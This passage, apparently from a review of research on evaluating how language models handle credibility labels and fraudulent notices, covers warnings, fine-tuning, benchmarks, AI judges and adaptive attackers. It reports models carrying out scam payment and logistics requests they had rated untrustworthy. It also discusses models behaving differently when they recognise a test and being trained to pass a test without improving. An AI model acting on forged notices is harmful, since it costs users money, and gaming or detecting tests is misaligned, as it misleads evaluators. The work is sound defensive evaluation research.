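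The type of risk seemed to matter more than the rating. Gemini refused every false request involving credentials or payments but carried out 48% of the false logistics requests, even though it gave those notices an average rating of 1.70. A model could not check many of the logistics notices, so these rates reflect caution more than skill at detecting lies. Adding obvious signs of a scam, such as spelling mistakes and urgent capitals, lowered the average rating by about one point but reduced harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

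The models behaved similarly with real material. On 104 fact-checked claims and 100 scam text messages that the researchers adapted for the test, the four models other than Gemini acted on 65% to 99% of the attacks they had rated untrustworthy.

### The cost of a warning

The warning in the table told models that fraudsters often use urgent deadlines, account checks and fees, and that they should verify such claims independently. It significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen. Longer warnings with examples of false notices worked no better.

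For Gemini, the warning cut harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but it also cut legitimate ones from 89% to 48%. Whether the warning helps overall depends on how common false notices are. If one notice in 100 is false, then among 10,000 notices the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions and block about 4,060 legitimate ones. To justify the warning, a harmful action would have to be about 185 times as bad as a blocked legitimate one. If half the notices were false, twice as bad would be enough.

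Kanaan and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 legitimate notices paired with the requested action. They trained control versions only on legitimate notices. The table shows how the models handled 204 real attacks and 203 legitimate requests.

| Model and test | Harmful: untrained | Harmful: control | Harmful: trained | Legitimate: untrained | Legitimate: control | Legitimate: trained |
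|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, rating first | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no rating | 92.2% | 97.9% | 70.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, rating first | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, no rating | 93.6% | 98.7% | 43.8% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Training reduced harm much more than the warning did, with little downside for Llama. But without the rating step, much of the protection disappeared, and Llama's results varied so much between three training runs that the real effect could be zero. Training only on legitimate requests made both models more willing to carry out attacks, so a developer who teaches an agent to use tools also has to teach it when to refuse. The trained models used the same four tools in the test as in training, so how they would handle new ones is unknown.

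### Separate tests for trust, answers and actions

Other studies have found similar gaps. In Kawada and Kellis's logic problems, models that correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it then used it 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem. Schuster and colleagues found that models' stated preferences between sources did not reliably predict their choices.

In the TrustSwap test, Su and colleagues told models that labels should affect only their confidence and their decision to search further. With this instruction, labels changed the verdict more often in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly because models switched to or from "not enough information". In the same prompt, they also advised models to hold back when all the evidence came from poorly rated sources, which probably explains much of the increase.

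A label test should therefore give the model three tasks, each in a separate conversation. In the first, the model gives a probability. In the second, it answers an ordinary question that doesn't mention trust, and a reader who can't see the label estimates the probability the answer conveys. In the third, the model has to act, for example by deciding whether to pay a "barbecue permit fee" when a page carries a warning about the payee. The test should accept checking with the issuer or asking the user as a response to a doubtful label, because a forced choice between paying and refusing would hide good behaviour.

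### Benchmarks on conflicting sources

The benchmarks below cover related problems, but none measures how much weight a label deserves. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) contains 458 questions with an average of about nine search results each. Trained annotators sorted the questions by whether and why the sources disagreed, and the researchers specified a suitable response for each type. For instance, a model should prefer newer sources when others are out of date, and describe both sides of a genuine debate.

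Only five of the benchmark's 458 cases involve misinformation, so one mistake changes the error rate on those cases by 20 percentage points. The benchmark also doesn't vary credibility labels. Researchers still use it, and *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) has four of the misinformation cases in its test set. The 62 cases of outdated information could be more useful, because a tester could add old verdicts to them.

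*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a benchmark of artificial business documents, some with planted misinformation or outdated evidence, that tests whether a system can identify the reliable ones. Adding labels of known accuracy to such documents would be fairly easy because the researchers already know which facts they invented.

Several scoring methods do not account for source reliability. *ConflictScore* (2026) treats every document equally, so a conspiracy site that contradicts a government report counts the same as a disagreement between two good sources. The scoring instructions in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) penalise an answer that blends conflicting sources without acknowledging the conflict. An answer could give a forged verdict far too much weight and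 still avoid that penalty by mentioning that a fact-checker disagrees.

*CommunityFact* (2026) has the opposite problem, because it uses Community Notes as the answer key. Its annotators must not let outside knowledge override a note. This is sensible for checking whether the researchers extracted the note's conclusion correctly, but a model that copied every note would get full marks. CONFACT does supply site ratings, but none are deliberately false.

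### Disputed claims

Measuring calibration error requires knowing which claims are true, but the claims where labels matter most are often disputed. Testers know the truth of claims about invented towns, but those claims are less realistic. For real claims, people who can't see the labels could recheck the original evidence, as Markowitz and colleagues did for ten of Trump's statements. The tester could also wait for an event to settle the question, such as a published council decision.

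Deference can also be tested without knowing which claims are true. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answer with the one its own stated beliefs imply. The paper studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, but the method would also work for labels. Suppose a model gives the barbecue claim a 30% chance of being false, and estimates that the label would appear on 90% of false claims and 30% of true ones. Those beliefs imply a ratio of 3 and, once the model sees the label, a 56% chance that the claim is false. If the model answers 80% instead, it is over-deferring relative to its own stated beliefs.

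*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models were more consistent in this sense. But even a perfectly consistent model could accept every forged label if it wrongly believed that nobody forges them.

### AI judges

Testers often use another language model to score written answers, and sometimes this works well. Guo and colleagues compared an AI judge's scores with those of two people on 70 questions and found a correlation of 0.92. They had picked that judge because it matched people best, so the figure may be slightly inflated.

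Judges do worse on some tasks that a label test would need, and a judge that is good at one task may be mediocre at another. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges. Their F1 scores for judging whether a source supported the claim that cited it ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close together to identify a best judge. GPT-5 mini was the best at judging whether a source was relevant but only fourth on support.

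An AI judge can also select unsuitable test material. For a separate part of their study, Kanaan and colleagues asked language models to write misleading stories and had GPT-4o mini select those that seemed credible and likely to spread. When two people checked 150 of the selected stories, they found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, eight misleading and none verifiably false. This was one reason the researchers wrote their 196 false notices separately. People should check a sample of both the test pages and the scores, and the judge shouldn't see the credibility label, because the label might influence the judge too.

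### Models that recognise a test and attackers who adapt

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Kanaan and colleagues used harmless placeholder addresses such as "link.example.com", which a model could take as a sign that nothing real was at stake. Asking for a trust rating may also hint at the test's purpose. Realistic copies of websites on an isolated network would remove some of these clues, and mixing the test cases with ordinary questions would make the cases harder to spot. The tester could also add an obvious clue that it is a test to half the cases and measure whether the answers change.

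Developers can also train a model to pass a particular test without making it better at weighing labels. Su and colleagues guarded against this by testing on label changes they had not used in training. Their small model, trained on swapped labels, also gave more stable verdicts when all the labels were removed, but the improvement was not statistically clear when each label was lowered by one level. Adding a reward for consistent verdicts seemed to help slightly with swapped labels but made the model worse with lowered ones. Testers should similarly keep some issuers, page designs and kinds of forgery out of training.

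Attackers also adapt, so a fixed set of forged labels measures resistance only to those forgeries. Kanaan and colleagues did not test attacks that adapt to a defence. A tougher test would let an attacker revise the forgery after seeing the model's answers, and would report the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts. The tester should also repeat the calibration measurements at several forgery rates.
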